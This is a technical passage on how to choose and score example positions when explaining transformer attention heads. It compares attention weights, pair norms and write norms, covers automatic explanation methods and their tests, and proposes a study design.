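The study used vectors for whole sentences, so its percentages may not apply to attention heads. But the warning about datasets is relevant to Neuronpedia's HeadVis pages, which Lin and Chanin built from a version of the Pile. The Pile combines many kinds of text, which should make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of how heads and neurons work together, makes this argument for its own examples, which came from at least two parts of the Pile for each neuron and head. It also acknowledges that the illusion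 could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

A single ranking of a mixed collection can still leave out whole kinds of text. If a head's output is largest on code, the top of a list ranked by output size could be entirely code even if half the collection is prose. Separate lists for code, encyclopedia articles, fiction and dialogue would show whether the same explanation fits each.

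Explanations can also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still gets a high score. It includes all the cases in which the feature activates, and a test with few other uses of "stop" won't reveal that it is too broad.

### Sampling the whole range

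A common remedy is to also show the reader examples with medium and low scores. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 500 learned features. They gave a language model 40 short examples of each feature and asked for an explanation. A second model used the explanation to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The new passages included ten activating passages from each tenth of the activation range and 100 that didn't activate the feature.

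Explanations written from the top examples were concise and good at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed many of the weaker activations and were less accurate on average than explanations written from the whole range. Some of the explanations written from the whole range, however, were too broad to be useful. If Paulo and colleagues had tested only on the strongest activations, they would not have seen the weakness of the top examples.

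Low-scoring examples can also make an explanation more precise. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) showed a language model examples of a feature from an image model and asked which of two new images would activate the feature more. For one image model's features on bird photographs, adding low-activation images to the top examples raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%. Accuracy rose in all eight combinations of dataset and image model, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, with the smallest gains on ImageNet, where the categories are less similar. The study didn't test attention heads, but the same-set head suggests that contrasting cases would be useful for heads too.

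The method takes some care to apply to heads, because softmax weights are never exactly zero and neither are most writes. Most learned features are inactive on most text, so a researcher can divide up just the nonzero activations. Suppose a head has a write norm of 10 at 10 positions and 0.1 at 990 others. The top tenth by write norm contains 100 positions, but only 10 are strong, so ten random examples from it will include one strong write on average. It is better to divide the positions into groups that each account for the same share of the total write norm. About half the groups will then come from the ten strong positions.

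Sampling across the range of scores can still miss rare behaviours. Ten examples from each tenth of the range give only 100 passages, so a kind of text that makes up 0.1% of the data will probably not appear.

New text can expose problems that samples from the original data don't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly generated passages that resemble their known examples. Eight features whose explanations scored above 0.9 out of 1 didn't respond to any of the new passages. Three of the eight may have failed to respond because the relevant text came right at the start of the passage. Luger and colleagues did a similar check when they tested the line-width head on every year from 1000 to 1999.

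### Automatic explanations of heads

With tens of thousands of heads to explain, researchers also ask language models to read the examples. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger includes a program for this, which selects the token pairs with the highest scores and prints the surrounding passage once for each pair, with different markers around the attending token and the token it attends to. After some worked examples, the prompt asks for one sentence stating which tokens the head attends to and from which tokens.

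The prompt doesn't include the scores or a description of what they measure, so the language model has no way to determine whether a pair was selected for a large attention weight or a long vector, or whether the first pair scored ten times as high as the last. If sinks fill the list, the natural explanation is that the head attends to the first token. Any number of pairs can also come from one passage, so a single repetitive document could supply all of them.

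The required sentence suits pair scores better than write norms. It leaves out what the head does with the information, so "attends to an earlier copy of the word" could describe both a head that promotes repetition and one that suppresses it. It would also be awkward for a head that averages over 50 tokens.

OpenAI's code tests an explanation by having a language model judge the five marked pairs with the highest scores and five random ones with scores below a tenth of the maximum. The result is an AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random high-scoring pair above a random low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

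This test takes little effort to run but is easy to pass. It leaves out all the pairs between a tenth of the maximum and the top five, so it can't detect an explanation that works only for the strongest cases. Random inactive pairs are also usually easy to reject. If a head attends only to surnames, the explanation "names" could get a perfect score as long as the five inactive pairs contain no first names.

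Neuronpedia offers the same method under the name *oai_attention-head*. In seven of the 20 recent outputs on its page, the explanation is only that something attends to the start of the text or sentence. Four others describe the start of the text attending to later words, which is impossible in a GPT-like model. But 17 of the 20 explain features of the residual stream, which activate at single positions rather than for pairs of positions, so the outputs are weak evidence of how well the method explains heads. They do show that a language model can write a confident sentence about attention when the material doesn't support one.

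### Computing all three scores in one pass

A researcher who wants to compare the scores can compute them together. Let z_i be the head's averaged value vector at position i, before the output matrix W_O. The write is z_i W_O, so its squared length is

‖w_i‖² = z_i (W_O W_Oᵀ) z_iᵀ

The matrix in brackets is the same for every position, so it only has to be computed once per head. In Llama-3.1-8B, z_i has 128 dimensions and the write has 4,096, so using the small matrix takes about one thirty-second of the multiplications needed to compute the write. Replacing z_i with a value vector v_j gives the squared length of a transformed value, and the pair norm can be computed from that and the attention weight.

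The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a batch of passages through the model and collect each head's attention weights, value vectors and z_i.
2. Use W_O W_Oᵀ to compute the write norms and the lengths of the transformed values, and multiply each attention weight by the length for its key.
3. Record three numbers for each query position: its largest attention weight, its largest pair norm and its write norm. Also record which key gave each maximum.
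4. For each head and score, keep the top k positions found so far, with at most one from each passage. Keep a random sample of other positions too.
5. After the last batch, compare the three lists.

Both pair scores should use the same rule for excluding sinks, or the comparison will partly measure the difference between the rules. To add the mean-subtracted norm, a researcher can estimate the average z from an initial sample and subtract it from each z_i before computing the length.

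Keeping only the top examples saves much storage. For Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, three lists of 100 examples per head contain about 307,000 entries. Storing every attention weight for one 500-token passage would take about 256 megabytes (128 million numbers at two bytes each). In the notes to their public code, Luger and colleagues recommend keeping only the largest weights in each row, or those above a threshold. The pair norm has to be computed before this filtering, because a pair with a small weight and a long transformed value could otherwise be dropped.

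The simplest comparison is the share of positions that two lists have in common. A low overlap doesn't always mean that the lists would lead to different explanations. If 5,000 positions have almost the same attention weight and all show the same behaviour, two lists of 100 could each draw from this group and share only a couple of positions. It therefore helps to check where each list's positions fall in the other rankings. The scores broadly agree if the top positions by attention weight are typically in the highest 1% by write norm, and disagree if those positions are typically near the middle.

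### Fast attention and linear attention

The attention weights take the most computation and memory to obtain. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention use a single combined operation, called a fused kernel, which returns z_i but not the weights. Write norms can be computed from z_i, but the other two scores require the researcher to recompute the weights from the queries and keys. Working through the matrix in blocks and keeping only the running maximum avoids storing the full matrix, but the researcher still has to compute the weights for every permitted pair, about 5 billion per head in a 100,000-token passage.

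Recomputing attention weights only at the positions with the largest write norms takes less compute, but it can't reliably find the positions with the highest attention weights because it skips those with small writes.

Linear-attention layers, which some recent models use for most of their depth, have no softmax weights to rank. In the simplest version, the output before the output matrix is

z_i = Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j

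where q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors. The model doesn't compute this sum pair by pair. It keeps a running matrix that summarizes all the earlier keys and values, and multiplies the query by that matrix. A researcher could calculate q_i · k_j for each pair afterwards, but these numbers can be negative or greater than 1, and they don't sum to 1, so they are not shares of attention. More elaborate versions fade or overwrite earlier information, which makes each token's contribution harder to separate. The write norm still works, as long as it includes any gate or normalization that the layer applies to its output. It is the only one of the three scores that carries over directly to models with both kinds of layer.

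### A direct comparison

No published study appears to compare the top examples from all three scores for the same heads, or the explanations people or models write from them. Such a study would be fairly easy to run with existing methods.

An experiment comparing the scores should start with a random sample of heads from every layer of several models, plus some heads that researchers already understand, such as the copy-suppression head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. For each head, the researchers would use each score to make a list of the top examples and a sample from the score's whole range. They would also make a control list of random positions. A language model would write one explanation from each list, using a prompt that leaves out how the examples were chosen. Every list should have the same number of examples and passages of the same length. For positions chosen by write norm, the prompt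 could mark the key with the largest pair norm.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a good design for testing explanations. It uses separate articles for writing and testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set. Two language models each write explanations and test the other's. The test includes active examples from each quarter of the range, random inactive examples, and harder inactive examples in which a similar feature is active. For an attention head, the harder examples could be pairs that a similar head attends to, or the same two words in a passage where the head ignores them.

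The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "active" in the test, because using any one of the scores gives an advantage to explanations from the list built with that score. The researchers should therefore test every explanation against all three scores and against the effect of ablating the head at each position. Ablation is the fairest standard because none of the lists uses it, though setting the head's output to zero still gives the write norm some advantage.

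If the explanations were computer programs instead of sentences, no language model would be needed to judge them. Hayes and colleagues grade a program by how much its predictions overlap with the head's real attention matrix on new text. They add up the smaller of the predicted and actual weights for every pair of tokens, then divide by the sum of the larger ones. This measure can give a high score to a program that describes only an attention sink. If a head always gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token, a program that predicts 1 for that token scores 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, while missing everything else the head does. If the first token's transformed value has length 0.05 and the others have length 1, multiplying both sets of weights by these lengths reduces the program's score to 0.045/0.15, or 0.30.

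The comparison would need about 200 heads to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02 in AUROC between two lists, if that difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 from head to head. At the rates Paulo and colleagues give, writing three explanations for every head in Llama-3.1-8B and testing each against four standards would cost less than $100, not counting the cost of running Llama.

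Reporting results for each head would be more useful than choosing one score as the best overall. The lists might lead to equally good explanations for heads that always attend to the previous token, but to very different ones for heads that are usually idle. The study should also ask the judge to predict which words the head makes more or less likely, since an explanation could describe L10H7's attention perfectly and still confuse the words it promotes with those it suppresses.
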